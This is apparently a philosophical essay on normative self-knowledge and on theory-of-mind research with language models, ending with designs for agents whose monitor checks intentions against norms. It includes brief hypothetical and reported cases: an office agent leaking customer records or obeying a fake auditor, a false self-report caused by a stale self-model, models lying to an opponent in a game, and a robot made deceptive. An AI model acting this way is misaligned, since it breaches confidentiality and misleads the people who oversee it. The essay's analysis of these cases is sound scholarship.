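The philosopher Akeel Bilgrami treats self-knowledge as part of being a responsible agent, rather than as the output of an inner detector. He starts from what P. F. Strawson called reactive attitudes, such as resentment, indignation and gratitude. I can reasonably resent a neighbour who opens my post to pry, but not one who does it while sleepwalking. According to Bilgrami, resentment makes sense only if the person knew the beliefs and desires he was acting on. So whenever we rightly hold someone responsible for an action, we already take him to know the beliefs and desires behind it.

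One difficulty for Bilgrami's view is that we also blame people for attitudes they don't know they have. A manager may pass over women for promotion while sincerely believing that he judges everyone on merit. A defender of Bilgrami could say that we blame this manager for failing to discover his bias, but would then be accepting that a good deal of conduct comes from states the agent doesn't know about.

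Bilgrami also distinguishes dispositions from commitments, both of which people call beliefs and desires. Someone has a commitment if she is ready to accept criticism for not living up to it and to try to do better. For example, a man might sincerely say that his health matters more to him than cigarettes, then light one an hour later. If he accepts criticism for this and tries again, he was right about his commitment, even though he also has a habit that conflicts with it.

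Robert Brandom describes conversation as a game in which each participant keeps score of what the others have said. They track a speaker's commitments, which are the claims she has to stand by, and her entitlements, which are the claims she has good enough grounds to make. If a salesperson says, "The client signed the contract on Monday," her listeners can hold her to that and ask how she knows. They can also hold her to whatever follows from it, such as the claim that the contract existed by Tuesday, even if she hasn't thought of it. If she later says that nobody drafted the contract until Wednesday, her two claims conflict, and she can't be entitled to both.

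On Brandom's account, people can easily be wrong about where they stand, though Moran's might suggest otherwise. For Brandom, a speaker's commitments depend on what her words imply, not just on what she had in mind. Suppose the office agent says, "I never send customer records outside the company," and then emails a print shop a spreadsheet of customers' birthdays. The agent may not have classed the spreadsheet as a customer record, but an employee who is keeping score will still count the email as a breach, assuming that a machine can hold commitments at all.

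What should happen next depends on whether we read the agent's sentence as a forecast or a commitment. If it was a forecast, the agent can correct it by saying, "I send customer records outside the company in about one case in four hundred," and if that figure is right, there is nothing more to correct. If it was a commitment, the agent has broken it, and giving an accurate figure doesn't fix that, because the employee wants the agent to stop sending records.

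McGeer (2015), in *Mind-making practices*, makes this contrast central to self-knowledge in general. She argues that when people's words about themselves don't fit their conduct, they need to adjust what they think and do, rather than track their inner states more accurately. She also holds that a person who fails in this way doesn't automatically lose her authority to speak for herself, which depends on whether she can still respond to the failure in word and deed.

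### Mindshaping

McGeer and Tadeusz Zawidzki apply the same idea to the whole everyday practice of attributing beliefs, desires and intentions. They think its main function is to shape minds to fit shared norms, which makes people easier to understand. By contrast, philosophers often compare this practice to a science that explains and predicts behaviour by finding its hidden causes.

*Mindshaping and the Intentional Control of the Mind* (Vierkant and Paraskevaides, 2012) explains Zawidzki's comparison with traffic. There would soon be chaos if drivers had to work out one another's intentions from moment to moment. They don't have to, because they have all learned the same rules and can expect others to follow them. When someone breaks a rule, the authorities normally correct the driver rather than rewrite the rule to fit his driving. McGeer points out that scientific theories work the other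 way round, because a failed prediction is a reason to revise the theory, not to reproach the objects it describes.

McGeer uses chess to show how someone can come to understand others by regulating herself. A beginner learns to make the moves that the rules allow and the situation calls for. As she improves, she and her opponents also start to see each other's plans. If an opponent moves a rook diagonally, she assumes that one of them has made a mistake, and they sort out which, instead of looking for a theory of the unusual rules he must be following.

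The most basic norms of everyday psychology concern what to believe given the evidence, what it is appropriate to want, and what to do given one's beliefs and desires. Someone who has learned these norms knows that a person who believes a bridge is unsafe should stay off it. When she says that she believes this herself, she tries to stay off the bridge, and others can rely on her to do so. McGeer argues that authoritative self-knowledge consists in this ability to make one's words and actions match.

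McGeer also argues against the idea that a self-report must rest on inner detection. On that view, "I think the bridge is unsafe" expresses a second belief, about the speaker's belief that the bridge is unsafe. But if the speaker needed a third belief to express the second, she would need a fourth to express the third, and so on without end. So people can express at least some of their beliefs without detecting them first, and McGeer asks why the belief about the bridge shouldn't be one of them. The argument shows that a self-report could be direct, but it doesn't rule out that some self-reports depend on detection.

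Critics might object that we also predict squirrels, though nobody has taught them any norms. McGeer replies that any animal flexible enough to survive has to act more or less sensibly given its needs and what it can perceive. A squirrel therefore complies with the norms of rationality, but it doesn't regulate itself by them as people do when they state a norm, discuss what it requires and try to follow it. If the company's mail server blocked every attachment, the office agent would comply with the rule about customer records in much the same way, without regulating itself by the rule.

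### How correction by others becomes self-correction

A child who says "I'll feed the cat" may at first mean little more than that she likes the idea. Her father still treats it as settled and reminds her at six o'clock. If she hasn't done it, he complains rather than concluding that she never intended to. From complaints like this she learns that "I will" requires more of her than "I'd like to".

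She also learns to answer a correction by apologising, offering an excuse, or arguing that the correction is wrong because it's her brother's turn. McGeer describes exchanges of this kind in which resentment leads to an apology and the apology to forgiveness. By apologising sincerely, the offender shows that she understands the norm and recommits to it, which gives others a reason to trust her. Such exchanges also let people negotiate what the norm is.

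Next, the child begins to address the corrections to herself. The psychologist Lev Vygotsky described this process in practical tasks. An adult helps a child with a jigsaw by asking questions and giving instructions ("Try the corners first"), and later the child puts the same questions and instructions to herself. Similarly, the girl can ask herself at six whether she has fed the cat. At first, she may only want to avoid a complaint. She has made the norm her own when she goes back to the kitchen because the cat needs feeding and she said she would do it, even though nobody would have found out if she hadn't.

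Words for mental states can play the same role. In *A new perspective on the relationship between metacognition and social cognition*, Zawidzki (2021) describes metacognitive concepts as tools that make people better thinkers and easier for others to predict. A teacher who keeps asking "Do you know that, or are you guessing?" gives her pupils a question they can ask themselves. Zawidzki thinks mastering these concepts depends on simpler forms of self-monitoring that don't involve concepts, and a feeling of hesitation might be one.

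McGeer doesn't think the process is ever complete. Adults forget, get lazy and give in to temptation, and they still need other people to keep them up to standard. She argues mainly from the chess analogy and familiar features of social life, and she doesn't trace these steps in the development of particular children.

### Shaping oneself

Deciding to do something is often not enough to make oneself do it. *First-person Folk Psychology* (De Bruin, 2016) describes someone who has decided to stop smoking but keeps starting again, even though he reaches the same conclusion each time he goes over the reasons. His partner suggests that he look at what triggers his smoking, such as stress or the company of other smokers, and ask his friends not to give him cigarettes. For Moran, this is bad advice in one respect, because it tells the smoker to manage himself as he might manage someone else. He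 would become alienated from his own attitudes, treating them as facts instead of answering for them with reasons.

Strijbos and de Bruin reply that Moran draws the line in the wrong place. A depressed man who gives in to a craving for drugs isn't taking responsibility for his state of mind, but one who goes jogging to clear his head may well be. Both influence their moods indirectly, though the jogger does so for good reasons, on the basis of a decision he can defend.

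De Bruin therefore prefers McGeer's broader notion of self-regulation, which includes making notes, asking for advice and changing one's surroundings. He distinguishes two ways people can make what they say match what they do. In upward self-regulation, they change their conduct. A man who tells his partner that their relationship matters to him might stop working seven days a week. In downward self-regulation, the same man admits after several failed attempts that he isn't going to change, and stops saying that he wants the relationship. If he does neither, other people will stop taking his word for what he wants.

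Víctor Fernández-Castro and Fernando Martínez-Manrique (2020) develop this into a general account of metacognition, which they call self-mindshaping. They argue that most theories allow two kinds of access to a mental state: knowing what it is, and controlling it, perhaps through a feeling that a memory search is going badly. They add a third, which is shaping the state and then committing oneself to it. Someone choosing between two concerts doesn't normally search her mind for a preference. She considers which band is playing better and which hall has better acoustics, and by the end she has a preference she didn't have before. They claim only that some metacognition works like this, and that neither of the other two kinds of access can account for it.

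The account also changes what matters about confabulation. The shoppers who explained their choice of stockings by quality were wrong about what had influenced them. Strijbos and de Bruin argue that the authority of such statements depends partly on what people do afterwards. A shopper who says she cares about quality, and who chooses by quality from then on, has lived up to her explanation. Her later conduct doesn't help an investigator who wants to know why she picked the right-hand pair that day, because it can't change what caused that choice.

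### Does mindshaping depend on mindreading?

McGeer and Zawidzki claim that people shape one another's minds, and that mindreading derives from this mindshaping and works as well as it does because of it. Peters, in *The Complementarity of Mindshaping and Mindreading*, argues that mindshaping and mindreading depend on each other.

Those who put mindshaping first say that we need shared norms to narrow down the endless possible explanations of what someone does. Peters replies that stereotypes also narrow them down, and that many stereotypes are accurate because people have noticed how things already are. Defenders of the mindshaping-first view also point out that we often criticise people who don't act as we expected, instead of revising our view of what they believe. Peters says this would make just as much sense if we attribute beliefs both to find out what people think and to influence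 it.

Peters argues that to judge that Tom believes something is to take it to be true that he does. We can't take something to be true at will, so we need evidence of Tom's actual state of mind. McGeer and Zawidzki might reply, in Brandom's terms, that we are only recording what Tom committed himself to when he spoke. But Peters thinks that if Tom says the supplier will deliver while looking unsure, we would hesitate to hold him to it. This seems right for many assertions, but it is less convincing for promises, which bind Tom even if he makes them insincerely or with doubts.

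Peters also cites a 1975 experiment by Miller and colleagues. Adults repeatedly told some children that they ought to be tidy and told others that they were tidy. The first group littered somewhat less for a while, then returned to the rate of children who had heard neither message. The second group's littering dropped sharply and stayed low. Peters infers that attributions shape people best when the speaker seems to believe them, which requires the listener to read the speaker's mind. However, the experiment didn't vary how convinced the adults seemed, and tidiness is a trait rather than a belief or an intention. The experiment also doesn't show that the adults had read the children correctly, because telling an untidy child that she is tidy might work too.

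Vierkant and Paraskevaides give a reason that applies more directly to self-regulation. To change a belief on purpose, one has to think of it as a belief. A deer that turns to look for a wolf changes its beliefs about where the wolf is, but it is only interested in the wolf. Their example of deliberate change is Pascal, who thought it prudent to believe in God but couldn't reach that belief by weighing the evidence, so he planned to go to mass and pray until it came. More ordinary self-control can work in the same way. A smoker may stay away from a party because she expects that, once there, she will judge one cigarette to be harmless. She is predicting her own judgement and treating it as a mistake, so she is using mindreading on herself, as Carruthers thinks people always do.

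Peters's case therefore casts doubt on the claim that shaping comes first. But it is compatible with most of the commitment view, since someone can read her own mind to keep her word.

### Attitudes that people discover

De Bruin notes that there are reasons to doubt whether Moran's account works for attitudes other than belief. Unwelcome desires are among the hardest cases for it. For example, a woman is pleased about a friend's promotion and then notices that she wants the friend to fail, though she didn't decide to want this. If she used the transparency procedure and asked whether it would be good for her friend to fail, she would answer no and wrongly conclude that she had no such desire.

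Moran and Bilgrami can both defend their theories by narrowing them. Moran can accept that she learns about this desire from the theoretical stance, by noticing her own reactions, but that she can't avow it because she doesn't endorse it. He would see the gap between what she can attribute to herself and what she can avow as a form of alienation. Bilgrami can say that the desire is a disposition and not a commitment, so it falls outside the kind of self-knowledge he describes.

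McGeer suggests that a person's values are those of her desires that she thinks she ought to have and tries to regulate herself by. The woman's wish to see her friend fail isn't one of them, but now that she has discovered it, she can stop herself from passing on an unkind rumour. De Bruin's version explicitly includes this kind of self-observation. He warns against too much of it, since someone who only observed herself would stop making up her mind. However, a person who was incapable of it could easily deceive herself.

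According to all these replies, people still have to find out some things about themselves before they can do anything about them. In practice, people often break their word because of states they haven't chosen. The office agent might be committed to keeping records inside the company but also tend to obey anyone who claims to be an auditor. If it knew only about its commitment, it wouldn't foresee that it might give the records to an outsider.

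### What normative self-knowledge requires

Normative self-knowledge takes at least four abilities, and an agent could have some of them without the others.

The first requirement is that the agent represents the norm. An agent whose mail server blocks all attachments doesn't need to represent a rule against sending them. The representation also has to be correct. In Wynn and colleagues' experiment, the model that wrote down three pointless habits along with the real rule represented a norm, but not the one the community enforced.

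An agent must also take itself to be bound by a norm. A visitor to an office may know that staff have to wear badges and see no reason to put one on. The office agent might likewise recite the rule about customer records as a fact about company policy and fail to apply it to its own emails. Taking oneself to be bound by a norm isn't the same as giving in to pressure. McGeer points out that some shared norms support unjust relations between races or between men and women, and de Bruin says that people sometimes need to criticize what those around them expect. Someone who regulates herself by norms should be able to conclude that she isn't bound by one of them.

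Then she has to notice when her conduct doesn't match the norm, which requires accurate information about herself. The agent that emailed the birthday spreadsheet could represent the rule and accept it, but it didn't recognise that what it was doing fell under the rule. In other cases the mismatch is in a state rather than an act, as when someone realises she is still relying on a figure she knows is out of date.

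Finally, the agent has to change because of the mismatch. If it stops emailing records to a supplier only because the supplier's address no longer works, its conduct has improved by accident. An agent that apologises but sends another file the next day has noticed the breach without correcting it. The change has to be one that wouldn't have happened if the agent hadn't noticed the mismatch, and it has to carry over to the next supplier who asks for records.

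## Can artificial agents model the minds and norms of others?

Most research on whether machines can represent beliefs and norms is about the beliefs and norms of others. Researchers ask a language model what a character in a story believes, what she will do next, and how her friends will react if she breaks a rule. If Carruthers is right that people know their own attitudes by interpreting themselves, an agent must be able to interpret others in these ways before it can know its own mind.

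### The false-belief task

The psychologists Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner published the best-known test of mindreading in 1983. *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn, 2026) gives a version of one of Wimmer and Perner's stories. Maxi and his mother keep chocolate in the blue cupboard. While Maxi is at the playground, his mother eats a piece and puts the rest in the green cupboard. When Maxi comes home, where will he look for the chocolate?

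The chocolate is in the green cupboard, but Maxi will look in the blue one because he thinks it is there. A child who reports what she knows will say green. None of the children aged three to four pointed to the blue cupboard, compared with 57 per cent of those aged four to six and 86 per cent of those aged six to nine.

The belief has to be false because, if Maxi had watched his mother move the chocolate, a child could correctly answer green without considering what Maxi thinks. But a child who always names the first cupboard will also pass the false-belief test. A child shows that her answer depends on what Maxi saw only if she says blue when he was out and green when he was watching.

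A child who passes the Maxi task has dealt with only one belief about the location of one object. The task doesn't test whether she understands what Maxi wants or intends. Psychologists also disagree about what it takes to pass. Some argue that children under two can do it when the test demands less language, while others think that only a test in words can show an understanding of false belief. A further problem with language models is that their training text may include the Maxi story and many others like it, along with the answers.

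### Language models take the test

To get around this problem, Michal Kosinski had an assistant who didn't know his hypothesis write forty new false-belief tasks. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, solved about as many as six-year-olds do, according to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026). Tomer Ullman showed that such successes could be fragile. In one classic task, someone finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and wrongly believes it contains chocolate. Ullman made the bag transparent, so the person could see the popcorn. GPT-3.5, an earlier model, often passed the original tasks but failed to recognise that changes like this removed the false belief.

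Kouwenhoven and colleagues ran a more systematic test on 17 models with public weights. They used 12 stories with 16 versions each. In half the versions, the main character was away when someone moved the object, and in the other half she saw it happen. The model had to complete a sentence about either where she "thinks" the object is or where she "goes" to get it. The model's answer was whichever of the two locations it gave the higher probability.

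Larger models did better when the character's belief was false but worse when it was true. The word "thinks" explains much of this. The results for OLMo 2 show the pattern. Its training data is public, so the researchers were able to confirm that the stories weren't in it. The figures are percentages of correct answers before fine-tuning, and guessing would give about 50.

| Size of OLMo 2 (billions of weights) | False belief, "goes" | False belief, "thinks" | True belief, "goes" | True belief, "thinks" |
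|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 29 | 77 | 75 |
| 7 | 4 | 56 | 100 | 69 |
| 13 | 54 | 94 | 90 | 19 |
| 32 | 83 | 98 | 75 | 35 |

The largest model tested by Kouwenhoven and colleagues was almost perfect on false-belief stories with "thinks". But when the character had watched the object being moved and the sentence used "thinks", the model usually named the object's old location. Testing only the false-belief stories would have missed this error.

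They suggest that the model has learned something about how people use the verb "thinks". Someone who says "Alex thinks that Bo went to the store" usually doesn't know whether Bo went, or knows that he didn't. If she knew he had gone, she would say "Alex knows". So "thinks" tends to appear where belief and fact differ, and a model may respond to it by naming the wrong place, whatever the story says. The verb affects people in a similar way, though the gap between true and false beliefs is much larger in the models.

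A steering experiment supports this explanation. The researchers calculated the average difference in internal activity between the "thinks" and "goes" versions. They then added it to the activity of a fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 while the model read the "goes" sentences. The model did better on false beliefs and worse on true ones. Subtracting the difference had the opposite effects.

The models may have some mindreading ability that the verb interferes with, and Kouwenhoven and colleagues don't rule this out. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes another experiment, in which researchers trained probes on two models with about 7 billion weights and used them to read off separately what the protagonist believed and what was true. The models therefore distinguished the two internally, although they may not use this information when they answer.

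Neither study included the strongest commercial systems. Kouwenhoven and colleagues also scored the next words directly, so the models couldn't work through the story in writing first. Fine-tuning models to follow instructions reduced the effect of "thinks", but training them to reason increased it.

### From a belief to an action

Suppose a shopper takes a sealed carton of sour milk to the till. We can ask whether she knows the milk is sour, or whether she will pay for it. Someone who answers the first question correctly should have no trouble with the second.

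Small language models often identify a character's mental state correctly but fail to predict her behaviour. Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026) tested three such models, including Llama-3.1-8B, in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*. On SimpleToM, a set of everyday stories, Llama identified the character's mental state correctly 99.4 per cent of the time but predicted her behaviour correctly only 28.9 per cent of the time. Random guessing would have scored about 50 per cent, because each question had two possible answers. Llama may have been predicting what someone who knew all the facts would do.

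Reminding the model of the character's mental state raised its accuracy on behaviour to 63.2 per cent. It could therefore often use the belief when reminded of it, but it didn't do so unprompted. The gap between recognising mental states and applying them also varies by test. On another set of stories the gaps were under 9 points, and on a third, one of the models did better at applying them.

Larger models show the gap too. *DialToM* (2026) compared how well 14 models inferred a speaker's state from a conversation with how well they forecast what would follow from it. The gap was statistically significant for every model in all three domains tested. It was largest for DeepSeek V3 and, among the capable models, smallest for Gemini 3 Pro. Llama-3.1-8B had a smaller gap than Gemini in one domain, but only because it was close to chance on both tasks.

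A model that predicts an action is still answering a question, whereas Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, asked models to act so that other characters would end up with particular beliefs. To make Liam believe that a coffee machine is in the kitchen when it is in the lobby, a model could send him into the kitchen while the machine is there, send him out again, and then move the machine to the lobby. Some tasks combined two or three such goals, or involved one character's belief about what another believed. For comparison, the researchers also wrote a story in which the same beliefs came about and asked the model questions about it. The model passed only if it answered all of them correctly.

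The item-by-item counts for the 440 tasks that involved a false belief give these pass rates:

| Model | Answering questions (%) | Acting (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 10 | Under 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84 | 34 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 81 | 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81 | 48 |
| GPT-5 | 77 | 80 |

The models in the middle of the table answered most questions correctly but often failed to bring about the beliefs. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, did equally well at both. It also got a question wrong on 102 tasks but still succeeded by acting in 74 of them, so a wrong answer didn't reliably predict failure. Slater and colleagues don't know why GPT-5 differs, but suggest that training models to act as agents may make tasks in this format easier for them.

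GPT-5 was also the only model to beat the 40 human participants, who used a click-and-drag display instead of text. People's results varied less than the models' results between settings such as a hospital and a wedding reception, which may mean that the models relied more on associations between words. The characters also went wherever the model sent them, whereas real people sometimes refuse.

An opponent who adapts is harder to play against. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had models and people play an employee who chose each round whether to work or shirk. The employer, a program that adjusted to the player's expectations, chose whether to inspect. GPT-5 earned about as much as people did. GPT-4.1 earned far less because it shirked in about 95 per cent of rounds, but it caught up when the researchers told it to predict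 the employer's choice before making its own.

The same instruction helped two other models, DeepSeek and Gemini 2.0 Flash, but DeepSeek's predictions were no better than chance and Gemini's were worse. At least part of their gain must therefore have come from playing less rigidly rather than from understanding the employer. In a second game, a disguised version of rock-paper-scissors, GPT-5 scored higher than human players against both simple and sophisticated opponents. Its scores rose as the opponents became more sophisticated, while people's scores fell slightly.

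Ackerman's *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling* (2026) provides the clearest evidence that some models track who knows what. Ackerman had 28 models and ten people play a text game in teams. In one scenario, a teammate sees a ball go into a box and leaves the room. Someone then moves the ball to a bag and puts a banana in the box. The teammate will have to name what is in the box, and a correct answer earns a point. The player can do nothing, or give up half a point to tell the teammate something or ask a question. In this scenario the player should tell the teammate about the banana, but if the teammate already knew, the player should do nothing.

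When models had to choose without writing out their reasoning, those older than GPT-5 did no better than chance. The most recent ones matched people at judging what others knew. Adding irrelevant events had little effect on the successful models, but adding more changes in what characters knew made them less accurate. We would expect this if they were tracking what characters knew, and a memorised pattern would explain it less easily. With written reasoning, even older models did well, and some models gave up half a point to lie to an opponent.

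Models still have plenty of room to improve on broader tests. *ZenGen* (2026) reports results for 20 models on 3,481 questions about mental states, social interaction and norms. The best model answered 72 per cent correctly.

### Norms and how people enforce them

Knowing a norm, recognising when it applies and anticipating how people will enforce it are separate abilities. A new employee may know that his office has a norm against taking other people's food from the fridge, but not realise that it applies to the open carton of milk, which belongs to Priya. Even if he does realise this, he may not know whether Priya will complain, say nothing or tell everyone else.

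Language models have learned a lot about familiar norms from their training text. In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (2025), GPT-4.5 predicted how appropriate people would find the behaviour in 555 scenarios. Its predictions accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in average human ratings.

This knowledge did not help in Wynn and colleagues' experiment on arbitrary house rules, such as replacing the word "because" with the made-up word "brimble". Nobody told the newcomer the rule, so it had to infer the rule from the others' messages and from their refusals to answer. The researchers define normative competence as the ability to work out, from interaction alone, which norms a community enforces.

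One of the add-on components used mindreading. It kept a record of what each member of the community seemed to believe about the rule and how each enforced it, but it still copied habits that nobody enforced. The researchers then limited messages to 200 words and added long-winded habits, such as writing a sonnet before answering, so that copying them left less room for the rest of the message. Most set-ups became worse at following the rule and at answering the exam questions, whereas a selective learner would have dropped the sonnets and kept the rule. A component can therefore include the right rule in its description and still fail to identify which behaviour the community is reacting to.

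In *Beyond Right and Wrong*, Rai, Kuang and colleagues (2026) tested the opposite inference, from familiar norms to what would happen when someone broke them. Their dataset, NormReact, contains 450 everyday violations, such as a man wearing his brother's underwear. They asked 871 people how the violator and observers would feel, and what the observers would do and should do. The observers were close friends and family, more distant acquaintances such as coworkers, or strangers. Six models answered the same questions: GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-OSS-20B, Llama 4 Scout and Gemma 3 12B.

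People's expectations depended heavily on the relationship. "Do nothing" made up 22 per cent of the responses they expected from close friends and family, 38 per cent from acquaintances and 60 per cent from strangers. Verbal or physical confrontation made up 35 per cent for close friends and family, 12.5 per cent for acquaintances and 8 per cent for strangers. Rai and colleagues explain this by differences in standing, since a sister may be entitled to object when it would be rude for a stranger to do so.

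The models predicted too much punishment. They predicted gossip and verbal confrontation where people expected nothing to happen, although four of the six shifted towards predicting inaction for strangers. When asked what observers should do, the models switched from gossip to confrontation, while people still preferred restraint. The paper reports inconsistent average scores for these predictions in different passages, but the models' predictions of what observers would do became less accurate as social distance grew.

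The models also underestimated the shame and guilt that people expect observers to feel. These emotions made up about 19 per cent of those that people expected in a violator's friends and family, who may feel implicated in what he did, but the models put the figure at between 4 and 11 per cent. The models did better on the violator's own feelings, and the three commercial models came fairly close to the human figures for guilt.

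Models with similar overall scores could make different mistakes. When predicting how strangers would react, Llama caught 96 per cent of the reactions that people expected, but 31 per cent of the reactions it predicted were false alarms. Claude raised fewer false alarms but missed more than a quarter of the reactions. As content moderators, Llama would be more likely to overestimate public anger and Claude to overlook it.

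The human answers are expectations, not observations of what people do. According to Rai and colleagues, people tend to overestimate how often others enforce norms. If so, the models are even further from the truth than the comparison suggests. The study covers only American norms, and each scenario had few raters, who often disagreed. The researchers didn't try different wordings of the prompt. They suspect that the models overestimate enforcement because online text contains more outrage than everyday tolerance, or because developers train models to condemn bad behaviour, but the study can't tell these causes apart.

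### Reading others and reading oneself

If Carruthers is right, self-knowledge draws on the same abilities these experiments test, so faults in those abilities should also affect self-knowledge. For example, if the verb "thinks" distorts a model's answers about Maxi, it might also distort the office agent's answer to "Where do you think this address is?" None of these studies tested this.

Nichols and Stich argue that detecting one's own beliefs takes a separate mechanism from mindreading, so an agent could pass every test of mindreading and know nothing about its own beliefs. On the metacognition-first view, an agent should be able to detect its own states before it understands those of others, as in robot designs that use the robot's own decision-making to simulate others.

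Ackerman's game also included a task about the player's own knowledge. The player sees an object go into a container, then leaves the room while others stay behind. If it will have to name the contents, it should ask its teammate, because someone may have changed them. People did about as well on this task as on the tasks about what others knew. Without written reasoning, no model did notably better than chance, not even those that matched people on the tasks about others.

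This apparent mindreading without self-knowledge may reflect another difference between the two tasks. When a teammate is out of date, the story includes what has changed, but when the player is out of date, the story contains no mention of a change. The model then has to infer that there may have been one, which may be harder whoever is involved. The task also concerns what a character called "you" could have seen, so it provides little evidence about whether a model can detect its own internal states.

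Several recent models reached human level on this task once they could write out their reasoning. They may have worked out what they knew from where they had been, much as they would work out what a teammate knew. This fits Carruthers's account fairly well, and it doesn't require an inner monitor.

*Theory of Mind and Self-Attributions of Mentality are Dissociable in LLMs* (2026) found that, in three small models, the tendency to claim a mind was separable from mindreading ability, both in the models' behaviour and in their internal activity. Developers had trained the models not to claim consciousness or emotions. When the researchers removed the effects of this safety training, the models attributed more of a mind to themselves. Whether a model claims to have a mind may therefore be poor evidence of how well it can work out what others believe.

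Normative self-knowledge also requires an agent to take norms as binding on itself. An agent can behave correctly without this if it expects punishment, like a child who feeds the cat only to avoid a complaint. An office agent guided only by expected punishment might withhold harmless files as well as customer records if it overestimated how often people object. If it then learned that nobody checks its outgoing mail, it would have no reason to withhold either.

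## How could an agent be built to know its own states and norms?

Engineers could build normative self-knowledge into an agent by giving it separate stores for its beliefs, its intentions and the norms that apply to it, along with a program that reads all three. Alternatively, the agent could learn it from people who correct it, as children do. Researchers have built robots with parts of the first design, while Dorsch's case for learning from correction is speculative.

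### An agent with a monitor

An explicit design usually starts from the belief-desire-intention architecture, in which a program stores representations of what it takes to be true, what it is trying to achieve and what it has settled on doing. The program doesn't necessarily examine these representations. Lewis and Sarkadi (2023), in *Reflective Artificial Intelligence*, cite a survey of such agents that found only one paper on reflection, and the agents in that paper merely followed set instructions for choosing how to deliberate. Lewis and Sarkadi compare something AI systems lack to Socrates' inner voice, which never proposed an action but could stop one.

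A designer could supply something like this voice by adding a store of norms and a monitor that can block an intention before the agent acts on it. The monitor would read the intention rather than the resulting email, much as Nichols and Stich's Monitoring Mechanism reads beliefs. If the office agent had this design and an employee asked it to get birthday cards printed for customers, one decision might go as follows.

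1. **It forms an intention.** The agent believes that the print shop needs names and birthdays by Friday, so it adds "send the birthday spreadsheet to the print shop" to its intentions.
2. **It predicts the act.** The monitor runs the intention through a self-model, which describes what happens when the agent sends something. The prediction is that the spreadsheet will reach the print shop and that the mail system will copy it to a supplier.
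3. **It checks the act against the norm.** The norm store contains "This agent must not send a customer record to an outside address". The belief store lists the spreadsheet as a customer record and both addresses as outside ones, so the monitor blocks the intention.
4. **It revises the intention.** The agent now intends to send the print shop only the card design and to ask the employee to print the names in the office. The monitor checks this plan too and lets it through.
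5. **It records why.** The log now holds the first intention, the breach that the monitor predicted, the norm and the replacement.

If the employee later asks why the print shop never got the names, the agent can answer from the log, whereas Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers had to come up with a plausible reason. If the company makes an exception for print shops, the agent can also use the log to find which decisions depended on the old rule and reconsider only those.

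The design can fail if the self-model no longer matches the process it describes. Suppose the company installs a new mail program that attaches the whole earlier conversation to every reply, but the self-model still predicts that only the new message will go out. The agent replies to a supplier and sends a customer's details in the old messages, but the log records no breach. If the agent then says that it sent no customer records, its statement matches the self-model but is false. To catch the error, the agent would have to compare its predictions with what it actually sent. Robots can do something similar for their bodies. *Experiments in Artificial Theory of Mind* (Winfield, 2018) describes a four-legged robot, built by Bongard and colleagues, that simulated its own body and could learn its new shape after damage.

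The norm store might also have no effect on what the agent does. A programmer might let the mail program send a message as soon as an intention appears, without waiting for the monitor. The agent would then correctly note that it was about to send the spreadsheet and must not, but the mail program would send it anyway. The agent could describe its norms and conduct accurately and still lack normative self-knowledge, because what it knew wouldn't affect what it did. An engineer could test for this by changing only the norm. If she adds "except to print shops" and the agent treats print shops as before, the norm probably isn't guiding it.

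### Robots that simulate themselves

Winfield and his colleagues at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory have built robots that predict and check their actions in roughly this way. Each has a "consequence engine" that simulates the robot, its surroundings and anyone nearby. The engine tests the robot's possible next actions, scores the results, and rules some actions out or recommends others. The robot's model of itself is much more detailed than its model of others. In most of the experiments, the robot models others as objects that move in a straight line unless something blocks them.

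In one experiment, a robot with the engine had to travel along a corridor past five others that could only avoid obstacles. It took a slightly longer path than a robot that simply reacted to what was in front of it, but none of the five came within its safety distance. In another experiment, two robots with engines approached each other. They passed without trouble in four of five runs. In the other, each predicted that the other would go straight on, so both turned into the same space and kept sidestepping into each other's way, as pedestrians sometimes do.

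The engine can also protect someone else. *Towards an Ethical Robot* (Winfield, 2014) describes a robot on its way to a goal while a second robot, standing in for a person, heads for a hole it can't detect. If all the first robot's possible actions leave the person equally safe, it picks one that is safe for itself. Otherwise it picks the action that is safest for the person, even if it risks a collision. With one stand-in, the robot intercepted it every time.

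The researchers then sent two stand-ins towards the hole at the same time and gave the robot no rule for choosing between them. In 33 runs, it saved just one in 16, both in 3 and neither in 14, although it had time to save one. The videos showed it setting off towards one, turning to the other, and arriving too late for both. In a later version, a humanoid Nao robot changed course like this in three of five trials. Winfield attributes these changes partly to the engine's constant recalculation, which could produce a new choice every second.

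In Bratman's terms, these robots had no intentions. No state inside them counted as a decision to save the first person, so they had no reason to carry on once the second came into view. Adding an intention store would help only if the robot treated each stored intention as settled until something important changed.

In some trials, the Nao robot could also revise its view of the robot it was protecting. It called out "danger!", and if the other robot replied that it had understood, the Nao reclassified it from irresponsible to responsible and stopped intervening. In a further experiment, on imitation, one robot understood another by using itself as the model, as Goldman thinks people do. When the demonstrator made a detour although the direct way was clear, the imitator inferred that the detour was part of the goal and copied it. When an obstacle had forced the detour, the imitator went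 straight to the end point.

Winfield realised only after the experiments that they were relevant to mindreading. He doesn't claim that the robots know about minds, but he thinks they have simple counterparts of beliefs, such as that the path to the left is safe. Their grasp of norms is weaker. The rule about people's safety is built into how the robot ranks its actions, and the robot has no separate representation of the rule that it could explain or apply to its past actions. Winfield has proposed, as a thought experiment, a robot that answers "Why did you just do that?" by rerunning its last action in the simulation and describing it. The ability to predict oneself and others can serve almost any norm. Winfield reports that it was surprisingly easy to turn an ethical robot into a deceptive one that competed with the stand-in or behaved aggressively towards it.

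### Proving what a monitor will do

The Nao robots had their checking machinery in a separate layer above the ordinary controller. Vanderelst and Winfield (2017) give two reasons for this in *An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition*. The layer can intercept an action just before the robot carries it out, and engineers can scrutinise the layer without analysing the rest of the system.

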